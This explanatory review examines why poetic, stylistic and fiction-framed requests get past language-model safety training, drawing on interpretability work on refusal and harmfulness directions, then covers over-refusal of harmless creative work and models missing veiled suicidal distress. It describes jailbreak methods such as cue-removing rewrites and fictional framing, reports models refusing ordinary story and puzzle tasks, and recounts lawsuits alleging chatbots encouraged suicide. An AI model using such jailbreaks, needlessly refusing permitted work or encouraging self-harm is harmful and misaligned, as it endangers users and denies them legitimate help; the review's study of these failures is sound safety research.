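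The size of the effect the study had to explain is also in some doubt. On the benchmark, verse drew far more unsafe answers than prose, but some poems may have asked for more than the originals did. In the 20 hand-labelled pairs, verse drew seven unsafe answers and prose drew six.

*When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) offers a better test of whether form itself makes a model more compliant. The team studied wording that sets the style of an answer. In "create a list of healthy snacks", for example, "create a list of" sets the style and "healthy snacks" is the subject. They took 2,134 harmful requests from seven test sets, cut each one down to its harmful subject, and gave both versions to 36 models. Of these, 32 gave unsafe answers more often to the full wording.

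This comparison has a weakness: a bare subject isn't a request, so a model may have had nothing to comply with. But Xiao and colleagues report the same effect in a controlled experiment where they added the style wording themselves. Models that gave more attention to the style words than to the harmful subject tended to show a larger effect (rank correlation 0.46). They found no significant correlation between the effect and model size.

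Xiao and colleagues' training experiment is more convincing because it changed the model. They trained some copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions that all asked for a poem, and other copies on 1,000 that all asked for a list. Training on poems sharply increased unsafe answers to harmful requests that also asked for a poem, and training on lists did the same for harmful requests that asked for a list. The increase was larger when more of the training data had the matching style. A model can therefore learn to associate a style with complying from harmless examples alone.

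The experiment used ordinary prose to request poems, so it doesn't show what happens when the request itself is in verse. It does suggest how verse could be both familiar and unfamiliar to a model. In the tales paper, Bisconti and colleagues propose that pretraining includes a great deal of poetry and safety training very little. If so, a model has many examples of poetry to engage with and hardly any of poems it should refuse.

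### Alarming words

Sorokoletova and colleagues also tested which features of a poem matter. They took 30 pairs of poems and prose requests and changed one feature at a time, such as alliteration, rhyme, metre, word order or imagery. They removed the feature from poems that had drawn unsafe answers and added it to prose that the model had refused, then checked whether the safety label changed.

Removing a device changed about 16% of labels on average, as did adding one, and no single device proved necessary or sufficient. Removing rhyme turned five of the 30 unsafe answers into refusals. Adding rhyme to prose turned seven of the 30 refusals into unsafe answers, but the researchers found that these seven changes came from the milder words they had substituted for openly harmful ones to make the lines rhyme, not from the rhyme itself.

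They then exchanged the vocabulary directly, moving the harmful terms from the prose into the poems. This changed the safety labels, while swapping in moderately neutral terms did not. The team's overall explanation is that several irregularities of style combine to keep out the words that safety training has taught the model to refuse.

The finding about vocabulary is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The paper doesn't report how many labels the vocabulary swap changed, or any control with arbitrary rewording. Zhou and colleagues found that even non-literary rewording changes some answers, so part of the 16% may come from the same instability.

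In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found a far larger effect. They argue that standard safety tests rely on "triggering cues", words and phrases so openly criminal that few people with bad intentions would type them. They removed near-duplicates from AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, which left only 207. They then had a language model rewrite each request without the cues and gave both versions to ten models. The average attack success rate rose from 3.86% to 87.54%.

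The results were similar on two other test sets. The average rose from about 11% to 79% on HarmBench and from about 4% to 88% on StrongREJECT. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to none of the original AdvBench requests and to 81% of the rewritten ones.

The rewriting replaced alarming language with neutral language. It also used fictional framing, moving the request from the real world into an invented setting with stand-ins for real people and institutions. Golchin and Wetter treat both changes as ways of removing cues and don't report separate results for them, so the 87.54% can't be attributed to neutral wording alone.

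It is also uncertain whether the request stayed the same, though Golchin and Wetter took more care over this than Icaro Lab did. Their model judge had a description of the original harmful aim and was supposed to rate an answer as safer if it served some other aim. An answer to a rewritten request also had to be practical in the real world to count as a success. But GPT-5.1 did both the rewriting and the judging, so if it misunderstood a request, that mistake could have affected both steps.

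Three human experts checked 100 answers. The judge agreed with their majority verdict on safety for 90% of the answers and on practicality for 94%. The experts agreed with each other less often, 82% of the time on safety and 77% on practicality, which suggests it's hard to tell whether advice about an invented world would work in the real one. They did not directly compare the rewritten requests with the originals.

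Both authors work at Labelbox, which sells data for training and evaluating AI models and could benefit if developers decided that the free public test sets were inadequate, so independent replication would help. But the effect is too big for moderate judging errors to explain. If half of the apparent successes on AdvBench were mistakes, the success rate would still be about 11 times the original.

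Golchin and Wetter infer from the models' behaviour that companies' own safety training depends on similar cues. They had no access to that training, so this is a guess, but it fits what Sorokoletova and colleagues saw when they swapped vocabulary.

When Zhou and colleagues translated harmful requests into Chinese, every English trigger word disappeared, yet the rate of unsafe answers rose significantly for only one of five models. The cues are therefore probably not particular words. A translation still states the harmful aim openly, whereas a metaphor leaves the reader to infer it. Safety training seems to have prepared these models much better for harm that is stated openly, in whatever language, than for harm they have to infer.

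### A competing task

The tales study also gave models an explicit assignment, which was to analyse a story as literature. Bisconti and colleagues argue that this assignment turns a harmful procedure into material for legitimate analysis, so a model that refuses fails at a task that looks harmless. Wei and colleagues called this pattern competing objectives, and their experiment with dictated openings showed that such conflicts can change a model's answer.

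Literary tasks lack an equally clean comparison because the tales study doesn't include the same story with and without the assignment. The closest evidence is gpt-oss-120b's much higher rate on the humanities benchmark than on the benchmark verse, and stricter judging may account for part of that difference. Bisconti and colleagues now think that mismatched generalization and competing objectives probably both operate in poems and in tales.

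The "poems" attack that Wei and colleagues tested in 2023 fits this explanation better than its name suggests. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) gives an example, which asks the model to write several short pieces, some of them in verse, but puts the harmful question in plain prose. If the small increase that Wei and colleagues measured shows anything about form, it's that a creative assignment around a harmful question can make refusal a little less likely. It isn't evidence that writing a request in verse makes models comply.

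### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

The explanations also predict different activity inside a model. If a poem works by hiding alarming content, the model's internal signal that a request is harmful should be weak, but if a literary task overrides refusal, that signal should stay strong while the signal for refusing falls. Researchers can measure both signals, at least roughly.

A model's activations at each token form a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers collect the activations for many harmful prompts and many harmless ones and subtract one average from the other:

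direction = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

The result is a "direction" in the space of activations. The more closely the activations for a new prompt line up with it, the more the model's state resembles its state on the harmful prompts. Researchers can add the direction to the activations or remove it while the model runs, to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

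*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that chat models which had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests gave unsafe answers after researchers removed a single direction from the models' internal activations. Adding that direction made the models refuse harmless requests. The experiment did not show whether the direction represented "this is harmful" or "refuse this", because models usually refuse harmful prompts and the two occur together.

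In the same year, Ball and colleagues compared 25 types of jailbreak on four open models. They measured a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction, and most of the successful jailbreaks weakened it. This supported the view that jailbreaks work by making a request look harmless to the model. The "poems" attack weakened the direction more than almost any other attack but was far from the most successful. It worked on 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B, while the best role-play attack worked on 97%. On another model, a role-play attack that seemed to weaken the direction less than "poems" did succeeded 97% of the time.

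Ball and colleagues measured harmfulness at the end of the instruction, which they knew also carries information about the decision to refuse, so they may partly have been measuring refusal. They repeated the analysis with an average over the whole instruction and reached similar conclusions, but the drop was smaller for most models.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by comparing the model's activations at two positions. At the last token of the user's text, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. A few tokens later, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

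Zhao and colleagues then tested the difference by adding each direction separately. They gave models harmless instructions, each followed by a question about whether the instruction could cause harm. The models were told to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no, so that a reply resembling refusal would mean the instruction was harmless. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although the same direction makes models refuse when they are asked only to respond to an instruction. This is good evidence that the two directions have different functions. Zhao and colleagues also found that, with some jailbreaks, the refusal signal fell while the harmfulness signal stayed high.

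Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, show that attacks differ in this respect. They measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B for three kinds of successful jailbreak:

| Kind of jailbreak | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| A persona for the model to adopt | Present | Suppressed |
| A reworded request | Suppressed | Present |
| A request disguised as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

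In the middle row, the model complied even though the refusal signal was present, which is hard for any simple theory to explain. Chua and colleagues list as a main finding that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but their own measurements suggest that these two signals don't fully determine what the model does.

Chua and colleagues also measured the signals over the first 32 tokens of the answer. Both signals were strong again for personas and rewordings, and the harmfulness signal partly recovered for code. They describe this as the model recognising what it is writing too late to change course. That may be right, but they built the harmfulness direction for answers by comparing harmful text with harmless text, so harmful text would match it almost by design. The measurement therefore shows that the activations reflect the harmful content, but it is weaker evidence that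 the model has judged that content harmful.

Ball, Zhao and Chua and their colleagues did not test requests in verse, so we don't know which row of the table a poem belongs in. Role-play in fiction probably resembles the persona attack. A metaphor that replaces every alarming word might resemble the reworded request, which would fit the evidence on vocabulary. The attention study by Sorokoletova and colleagues can't settle this, because they did not analyse the activations that both signals come from.

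There may be no single answer for all poems, but Ball and colleagues found something common to different jailbreaks. They computed the average change that the "poems" attack causes in a model's activations, then subtracted it while rerunning successful attacks of many kinds. Between 0% and 4% still succeeded, depending on the model, compared with 57% to 71% when they subtracted a random change of the same size.

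Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, argue that such averages hide too much, because different attacks, and even the same attack on different subjects, may work by changing different internal concepts. They therefore explain one jailbreak at a time. Their method takes a request the model refuses and a jailbreak version it answers, then looks for the smallest set of internal features that brings the refusal back when restored to their original values. On a Llama chat model, about six changes were enough on average, while earlier methods usually failed even after 20.

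If Kumar and Ahuja are right, two poems on different subjects may get past the same model for different reasons, and an average over 1,200 poems would not show either reason.

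## How often are harmless metaphors, poems and stories refused?

In a large public log of conversations with OpenAI models, the models refused about 2% of requests for stories with no explicit content and about 23% of requests for explicit stories, a category that covers sexual, fetish and body-humour material.

Those models are now old, and the figures cover requests for stories, not requests written as poems or metaphors. There is much less evidence on newer models. It includes a benchmark from October 2026 in which Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless prompts about interactive stories as dangerous cyber content.

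### Who asks for stories

Estimates of the share of chatbot use that involves fiction range from about 1% to 34%, depending mostly on whose conversations researchers counted. The low figures come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which used an automated system to sort a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic. Two summaries of that study, *What do people actually use ChatGPT for* and United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, give its shares for fiction and for role-play.

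The high figures come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI models. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) looked for fiction in the first release, which covers April 2023 to May 2024. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) looked for story requests in a later, larger release.

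| Conversations studied | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, representative sample | Writing fiction | 1.4% |
| ChatGPT, representative sample | Games or role-play | 0.4% |
| WildChat, first release, English | Conversations with any fiction | 34% |
| WildChat, first release, English, one conversation per user | Conversations with any fiction | 7.1% |
| WildChat, later release, English prompts of 20 words or more | Prompts asking for a story | 10.8% |

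A few very heavy users account for the drop from 34% to 7.1%. Two percent of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and one of them started nearly the same scene thousands of times. WildChat also required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to ask for prohibited material. The dataset is a poor measure of how much fiction the average user requests, but it shows what the requests look like.

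Even the low figure describes a lot of writing. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.4% would be about 35 million.

The company figures are incomplete. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts 11% of use under "expressing", but this category combines play with personal reflection, so it doesn't show how much use is creative writing. Gupta and colleagues point out that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic content, although 27% of the fiction conversations in WildChat were sexually explicit. The companies may have counted such conversations under a broader category. The table also has no separate share for poetry or for people who phrase an ordinary question as a metaphor.

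They also don't cover services built for role-play. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) examined 2.1 million English-language characters that users created on one such service. Many came from existing fictional worlds, and the storylines included toxic relationships and arranged marriages. Users quoted in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) say the same service helps them get past writer's block and describe it as a partner that surprises them. Dark subjects are a normal part of this kind of writing, so a safeguard that reacts to them will be triggered often.

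### Refusals in the public log

The 2% and 23% refusal rates come from Deshmukh and colleagues, who collected 275,635 story prompts. They used a language model to identify explicit prompts, which made up 43.5% of the total, and a classifier called WildGuard to detect refusals. If both rates hold across the whole collection, the models refused about one story prompt in nine, and about 90% of the refused prompts were explicit.

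Most of the 23% is probably not over-refusal in the strict sense, because a model that declines to write erotica may have interpreted the request correctly and be following its developer's content rules. Whether those rules are too strict is a separate question, and OpenAI has announced plans to allow erotic content.

The 1.9% for other stories is closer to a rate of mistaken refusals, but some of those prompts asked for violence or were attempts at jailbreaks, so some of the refusals were correct. The rate is also low enough that a small error rate in WildGuard could change it noticeably.

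Both WildChat studies kept only English conversations, which were about half of the first release. Their figures therefore can't show whether models refuse more often in other languages, including those whose everyday speech relies heavily on idiom.

Deshmukh and colleagues also found that after a sensitive prompt was refused, 17% of the prompts that followed were the same text sent again within two hours, compared with 8% after an answer. For the average user, about 36% of these repeat attempts succeeded. Among users who had tried both in the same conversation and in a new one, the success rate was 7% in the same conversation and 28% in a new one.

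The text was the same each time, so its content can't explain the difference. A likely reason is that in the old conversation the model's input includes its earlier refusal, and it continues to refuse. A writer who doesn't know this may conclude that the subject is forbidden, even though the model would have written the scene in a new conversation.

### Tests made of harmless prompts

Logs show what people really ask, but someone has to decide afterwards which requests were harmless. Over-refusal tests avoid this by starting with prompts that their designers believe are harmless but that resemble harmful ones:

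over-refusal rate = refusals of harmless prompts ÷ all harmless prompts

The first such test for language models was XSTest, from 2023. Its 250 handwritten safe prompts cover ten types, including figurative language. A question about how to kill time at an airport would belong to that type, because "kill" is alarming only if the model takes it literally. With about 25 prompts per type, a single refusal changes the figurative language score by four percentage points. The overall XSTest score is a poor measure of how a model handles metaphor, since the other nine types test something else. The figurative prompts are everyday idioms in plain questions, so a model could answer all of them and still refuse a long allegory.

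Later tests are much larger because language models write the prompts. OR-Bench has about 80,000. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, applied the method to models that make images, and their procedure shows what such scores mean:

1. They took harmless prompts from an existing test for text models and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turn them into requests for pictures. For violence and discrimination, Gemini wrote new prompts.
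2. Gemini then removed any prompt that had become harmful. In a check by human annotators, more than 92% of the prompts it passed in each category were indeed harmless.
3. They sent each remaining prompt eight times to another model, Chameleon-7B, and kept those it refused often enough.

Because of the third step, the 4,600 prompts are unusually likely to cause refusals, so a model's score on them is not the rate an ordinary user would experience. The step also removes some figurative prompts for being too easy. One that Cheng and colleagues describe as too innocuous showed a cartoon character "annihilating their fear of public speaking", with the fear drawn as a monster. They also found that advanced image models typically did not refuse prompts about invented groups, such as unicorns barred from public schools. This is modest evidence that models handle obvious metaphor and fantasy fairly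 well.

Image models handle less obvious cases worse. FLUX1.1-Pro and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 refused to illustrate a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game Minecraft, while two other models accepted. The prompt names the game, so the harm is plainly imaginary, but "destroy infrastructure" would be alarming without that context.

The same model can also refuse harmless requests at very different rates in different products. DALL-E 3 refused 7.5% of harmless prompts about individuals' privacy through OpenAI's programming interface, and 88% through a version inside ChatGPT. Over-refusal therefore depends on the whole system around a model, and a score from the programming interface may not match what a writer sees in the app.

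Across models and subjects, higher refusal rates for harmless prompts tended to accompany higher rates of safe responses to harmful ones (rank correlation 0.898). Cheng and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off. The correlation shows that the image models of 2025 still had this trade-off, but it doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable. For text models, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused fewer harmless prompts than its predecessor and gave more safe responses to harmful ones.

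None of these tests compares responses to the same harmless request in plain prose and in verse. The closest evidence is from Zhou and colleagues, who found that models accepted some harmless prompts but refused reworded versions of them. None of the rewordings was literary, so turning a harmless request into a poem or allegory could have a smaller or larger effect on refusals.

### Four prompts from story designers

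*The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) uses tasks closer to professional work. It measures how well AI tools help people design interactive digital narratives, which are stories, such as games, in which the audience's choices affect what happens. The tasks include dialogue, backstories, maps and puzzles. The prompts were not chosen to look dangerous, so refusals were an unwelcome by-product.

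Claude Fable 5 refused four of them. One asked for a plot to fit an existing outline, one for a system of rules, and two for puzzles. Anthropic's filters categorised all four as "violative cyber content", and the refusals persisted through several attempts. The paper doesn't print the prompts, so the trigger is uncertain. One guess is that a puzzle about getting past a lock or a guard may use the same words as a request to break into a computer system.

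According to the benchmark's task list, Fable 5 received at least 44 prompts for text or code, so four refusals would be a rate of at most about 9%. That is well above the 1.9% in WildChat, but four is a small number, and a different set of puzzles might have produced no refusals. Anthropic also deliberately accepts some false alarms, as its "safety margin" in biology showed, so the filters may have been working as intended, though that wouldn't help the designer who needed the puzzles.

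Other models also refused harmless requests. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a story about escaping from a mental hospital. Claude Sonnet 5, which the team used to grade the results, twice refused to grade a puzzle task that Gemini 3.5 Flash had completed.

Koenitz and colleagues report that some refusals disappeared when they tried again, and that others required them to state in the prompt that the content was fictitious. They don't say which remedy worked for which refusal.

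A classifier that reads only the request should normally give the same text the same verdict every time. If a second attempt succeeds, the difference is probably due to chance, either in the model's own decision or in the draft that an output classifier saw. The four cyber refusals were more consistent with a fixed verdict on the prompt. The other decisions must have been close, and the writer's purpose hadn't changed between attempts.

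The label is more troubling because the system can't check it. Both an honest designer and someone who wants a working attack can call a request fictional. If the label alone changed the decision, the safeguard relied on a claim anyone could make. Golchin and Wetter's rewritten harmful requests, which also used invented settings, suggest that such signals can mislead models in the other direction too.

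A more charitable reading is that the label may have led the model to write something more clearly invented, which would be safer to release. Another is that the label may have done nothing, and the prompt succeeded because it was tried again. To tell these explanations apart, the team would have had to send each refused prompt many times with the label and many times without it, and do the same with harmful prompts.

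Several models did badly on the benchmark at first because they wouldn't make things up, not for safety reasons. When asked about a player character's childhood fear of bananas, one model replied that it had no specific game in mind and didn't want to invent details. Telling the models that they were narrative designers solved this. Counting such replies as over-refusal would mean blaming safety training for a habit that probably comes from training models not to state falsehoods.

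### What writers say refusals cost them

Interviews with writers can show which kinds of work are affected, but not how often. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), comedians who had used ChatGPT and Google's Bard said that filters got in the way of sexual material, dark humour and offensive jokes. One said the model stopped helping with dark material because it seemed to treat the jokes as a sign of suicidal intent.

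Their main objection was that filters intervene too early. Comedians often begin with crude or unfair material and then cut it or make it acceptable, but a filter can block that material in the first draft, before the writer has judged it. One participant argued that writers moderate themselves anyway, since they won't use bad material just because a model produced it.

Several also said that the filters treated people unequally. A comedian asked for a monologue about Asian women and received a statement about respect and inclusion. Another participant then asked for one from the perspective of a white man, and the model wrote it. A third couldn't use the terms "white supremacy" or "terrorist" and had to find other words. These are single attempts with models from around 2023, and the two monologue requests were worded differently. But we would expect this pattern from a safeguard that reacts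 to sensitive words, because people who write about racism need those words more often.

A model can accept a harmless creative request and still not write what the user wanted. In *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models* (2023), a writer asked GPT-3.5 for a story and got an ending in which four friends create something true to themselves. The writer called it moralistic and asked for a cynical version. Another writer wanted alligators that were "unreadable and neutral" rather than kind. Both stories would pass an over-refusal test because the model wrote them. A novelist may find a villain who keeps turning nice more of a nuisance than an open refusal, which at least makes it clear that another tool is needed.

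Stating a literary purpose didn't always help with these older models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase refusals, includes a user who asked for an insult and explained, "I need this for my book". Vicuna-13B, an early open model, refused on the grounds that it was not programmed to demean anyone. It also refused to write a story in which a man makes a woman pregnant, a common plot element in literature.

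### The case for tolerating refusals

These refusals are arguably a minor inconvenience. The WildChat rate for non-explicit stories is low, a second attempt often works, and a writer can usually turn to another model or write the scene unaided. Many people would accept a few blocked puzzles if that stopped a serious cyberattack. The strength of this argument depends on how many attacks the filter stops, which none of these studies of writers measured.

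*Beyond Compliance* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) argues that refusals can be good for writers. The researchers asked 22 creative writers to bring three requests each from work in progress, one for planning, one for drafting and one for revising. They had instructed GPT-4o to refuse these harmless requests in several tones, from apologetic to insulting. Each refusal explained why AI was unsuitable for the task and suggested three alternatives, such as visiting a café or keeping a journal. Each writer read at least 18 refusals.

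Many people found some of the refusals useful. One had been ready to edit whatever the model produced, but after the refusal decided to look for real experiences first. Another, who wanted feedback on a story about a real religion, took the refusal as a warning that the model might mislead them. One said they would like the model to refuse to help with any creative process, because creativity needs practice.

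The same writers disliked refusals at other moments. One said a refusal would spoil their enjoyment if they already knew what they wanted. Another warned that a refusal at the very start, when ideas are still unclear, might make them give up. The writers also differed on tone. Some enjoyed being provoked, while others found it inappropriate for a tool to call them lazy.

The study supports a refusal feature that writers could switch on, but it doesn't support mistaken safety refusals. Its refusals were meant to reduce reliance on AI, and participants knew they were coming. Participants were also reacting to sample responses in a session rather than trying to meet a deadline. They valued a reason that fitted their own beliefs about writing, together with something else to try, whereas a designer whose puzzle is marked as violative cyber content gets a false reason.

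## What happens when a person in distress speaks in metaphor or through a story?

The model often responds to the metaphor or story and misses the person's distress. In *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave eight models messages that hinted at suicidal thoughts without stating them. On average, 56% of the replies were suitable. The families of several people who died by suicide allege that a chatbot adopted their relatives' figurative language and encouraged them.

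People in distress usually speak indirectly because the subject is hard to name, not because they want to get past a safeguard, and the danger is to themselves. But the difficulty is much the same as with a disguised attack, because when someone writes about wanting to disappear, the model has to infer the danger.

### Why people speak of suicide indirectly

In the interview study *On the margins of suicide*, young women found it hard to discuss suicide and self-harm in the first person, or to use the words at all. They talked about other people, or described their own experiences through metaphors and illustrations. One said she had never wanted to kill herself but had wanted to hide in a hole, and to come back if there turned out to be a solution. It is unclear from this statement alone whether she was denying a wish to die or describing one.

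Other people say nothing about their distress. *Men's Behavior and Communication in the Days Prior to a Suicide* is based on interviews with relatives of men who had died by suicide. Five relatives said the man had spoken of suicidal thoughts directly, three recalled indirect remarks, and seven said he had never mentioned suicide or death. One man made his indirect remark with a laugh, in a family used to macabre jokes, and his relative didn't believe it. These are memories from a small group, and a man might tell a chatbot what he hides from his family. Still, the interviews suggest that even a system that understood every hint would miss some people, because some give none.

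People may also hint at suicidal intent by saying goodbye. *A Psychometric Pilot Study Examining the Functions of Suicidal Communications* cites a sample of men who had attempted suicide, 38% of whom reported saying goodbye to loved ones first. Someone who asks for help with a letter or a poem of thanks could be preparing that kind of goodbye, but almost always isn't.

Indirect language is a weak sign of danger because people commonly use it to talk about any death. *Characterizing the Language Used to Discuss Death in Family Meetings* examined conversations between clinicians and the families of critically ill infants. Of 406 references to death, 19% were phrased in terms of survival, such as "not survive", and clinicians used this phrasing about as often as families. In 21 of the 33 meetings that touched on death, people discussed decisions that might lead to death without mentioning death.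 *Communication Matters*, which is about talking with dying patients, recommends metaphor as a way for people who hesitate to be direct to start talking about death.

Culture adds another difficulty. Psychiatrists and anthropologists use the term "idiom of distress" for a community's shared way of expressing suffering. Shona speakers in Zimbabwe, for example, use *kufungisisa*, "thinking too much", for a state that can overlap with anxiety and depression. The phrase sounds like a mild complaint in English, but it isn't a sign of suicidal thoughts either, so a model would have to recognize the idiom and still get more information about how the person is.

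### Do language models notice?

Chatbots seem more consistent when the danger is plain. Fortune (2025) describes a study in which McBain and co-authors put 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots. Psychiatrists and clinical psychologists helped write the questions and grade their risk. The chatbots regularly refused to answer the six riskiest. When they declined a question, they generally suggested contacting a friend, a professional or a hotline. Their responses varied on high-risk questions that were slightly more indirect. All 30 items were questions, so the study provides little evidence about how chatbots respond to someone who describes a feeling without asking for anything.

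Li and colleagues tested that situation. They built their messages in four steps:

1. They chose a pattern of thought that psychologists link to suicide risk, such as associating oneself with death or treating one failure as total.
2. They combined it with a condition or event, such as loneliness, bereavement, unemployment or bullying.
3. They had a language model write a message that implied the thought without stating it.
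4. Two annotators read each message, and the team kept it only if both thought it contained suicidal ideation.

This left 1,308 messages, averaging about 250 tokens. Eight models answered each message twice, once with a standard instruction and once with an added warning about the person. GPT-4 then scored the replies out of 100 and judged whether each was suitable. A suitable reply had to avoid making the distress worse, go beyond general reassurance, avoid encouraging dependence on AI, and suggest professional or social support. Li and colleagues called any reply that scored below 60 harmful, so "harmful" here means a poor score and not an observed injury. The figures are percentages of replies:

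| Model | Suitable, standard | Suitable, warned | Harmful, standard | Harmful, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.7 | 87.9 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 64.1 | 53.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8 | 34.3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.5 | 62.8 | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.2 | 48.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48.9 | 36.9 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.8 | 35.0 | 20.3 | 10.5 |
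| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.8 | 25.4 | 13.6 | 6.1 |

Most of the unsuitable replies weren't harmful by this measure, but were closer to polite sympathy that didn't direct the person to anyone. The models also scored lower on messages without an identifiable life problem such as debt or a break-up. These messages give a reader the least information.

When the models were warned, the rate of harmful replies fell for seven of the eight, which supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that models do better with a warning. But the share of suitable replies also fell for six, and DeepSeek-R1's dropped by almost half. The wording of the warning may explain the drop in suitable replies. It mentioned "existential concerns about purpose, belonging, and meaning" and included an instruction to respond carefully, but it never mentioned suicide. A model could reasonably have responded to that wording with a gentle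 discussion of philosophy and left out the suggestion to seek support that a suitable reply required. The experiment therefore doesn't show how models behave when they are told that someone may be suicidal.

The study has two larger problems. First, despite the paper's title, the team scored the models' replies and did not ask the models whether they had noticed a risk. A model might recognise the danger and still answer badly, or answer kindly and sensibly without recognising it. Second, Li and colleagues describe no comparison group of sad but harmless messages. A model that treated every unhappy message as a possible suicide could therefore score very well, and the test would not record the harm to people who were not suicidal.

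The messages are also artificial. Some of the thought patterns come from a psychological test of how quickly people pair words about themselves with words about death, which doesn't measure how people write. All eight models are now old, and current ones may interpret these messages much better. The study is reasonable evidence that models of early 2025 often gave inadequate replies to veiled distress, but its percentages are a poor guide to how chatbots respond today.

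### The Setzer, Raine and Gordon cases

The lawsuits concern real conversations, but the accounts of them below are the families' allegations.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of role-play with a character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that in their last exchange he suggested he could "come home" to the character, and the character urged him to. Within the fiction, the phrase described a reunion, but Garcia understood it as referring to his death. The exchange didn't require an alarming word from either side, and a model trained to stay in character would be likely to continue the scene.

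Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output as free speech. The judge rejected that argument and let most of the claims go ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The ruling did not determine fault. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. In their *First Amended Complaint*, his parents allege that ChatGPT proposed the fictional framing itself. By their account, when he asked about suicide methods, it offered to help if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle", and said it was also there for him if his reasons were personal. When he asked a more specific question, it first responded with crisis resources, then answered after he said the question was for a character. Later, they say, it praised his description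 of his planned death in literary terms and compared it to the ending of a story.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death by suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot directed him to help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* adds the company's argument that he broke its terms of use and repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings.

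The parents and OpenAI both say that ChatGPT gave crisis resources and that a disguise was involved. They disagree about who was responsible for the disguise and whether it hid anything. According to the complaint, their son had told ChatGPT openly that he was suicidal, and OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with over 90% confidence. If that is right, the system already had plain evidence of danger when a claim about fiction changed its answer, so the main failure was not in interpreting indirect language.

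Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old in Colorado, died in November 2025. He started using ChatGPT in 2023, mainly for silly stories and inside jokes with his partner, according to 404 Media's *Tell Everyone*. His mother, Stephanie Gray, alleges that he later came to depend on it emotionally. Courthouse News' *Mother says ChatGPT used son's favorite book to encourage his suicide* describes her claim that he had told ChatGPT he did not want to die, and that it still reinterpreted the children's book *Goodnight Moon* as a way of accepting death.

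By this account, Gordon wasn't disguising a request and the dangerous interpretation came from the model, so a better filter for disguised requests would not have helped. A check for operational detail could also have missed much of the alleged harm, which was encouragement written as literary commentary. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* quotes a press statement, not a legal defence, in which an OpenAI spokesperson calls the death a "very tragic situation" and says the company is reviewing the filings.

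On February 3, 2026, a judge ordered the Raine and Gordon cases against OpenAI coordinated with ten others and paused all twelve until a trial judge took over (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI had supported coordination, and Adam Raine's father had opposed it. The order dealt only with procedure. On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that families were still fighting their cases in San Francisco.

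One of the newer lawsuits, which Tech Justice Law announced in October 2026, concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His father told KQED that "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", the ancient Greek idea of a life well lived, came up 32 times in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions. He believes the conversations convinced his son that someone of good character was bound to suffer. A safeguard that looks for references to death would be unlikely to flag either word.

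### Answering both the poet and the person at risk

*Looking for Razors and Needles in a Haystack* points out that people also write about suicide as artists, journalists, researchers and therapists. A widow might ask for help with a poem in which she lies down beside her husband under the snow. She may be describing grief, or she may want to die. A crime novelist who needs a farewell letter for a character might send nearly the same request as someone who needs one for themselves.

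If the model answers the widow with a crisis script, a fixed message with a hotline number in place of the help she asked for, she learns that it won't talk about her husband's death. This does less harm than missing someone in danger, but the harm isn't trivial for a grieving person who has found one way to talk about her loss. The chatbot that stopped helping the comedian because of dark jokes made the same mistake.

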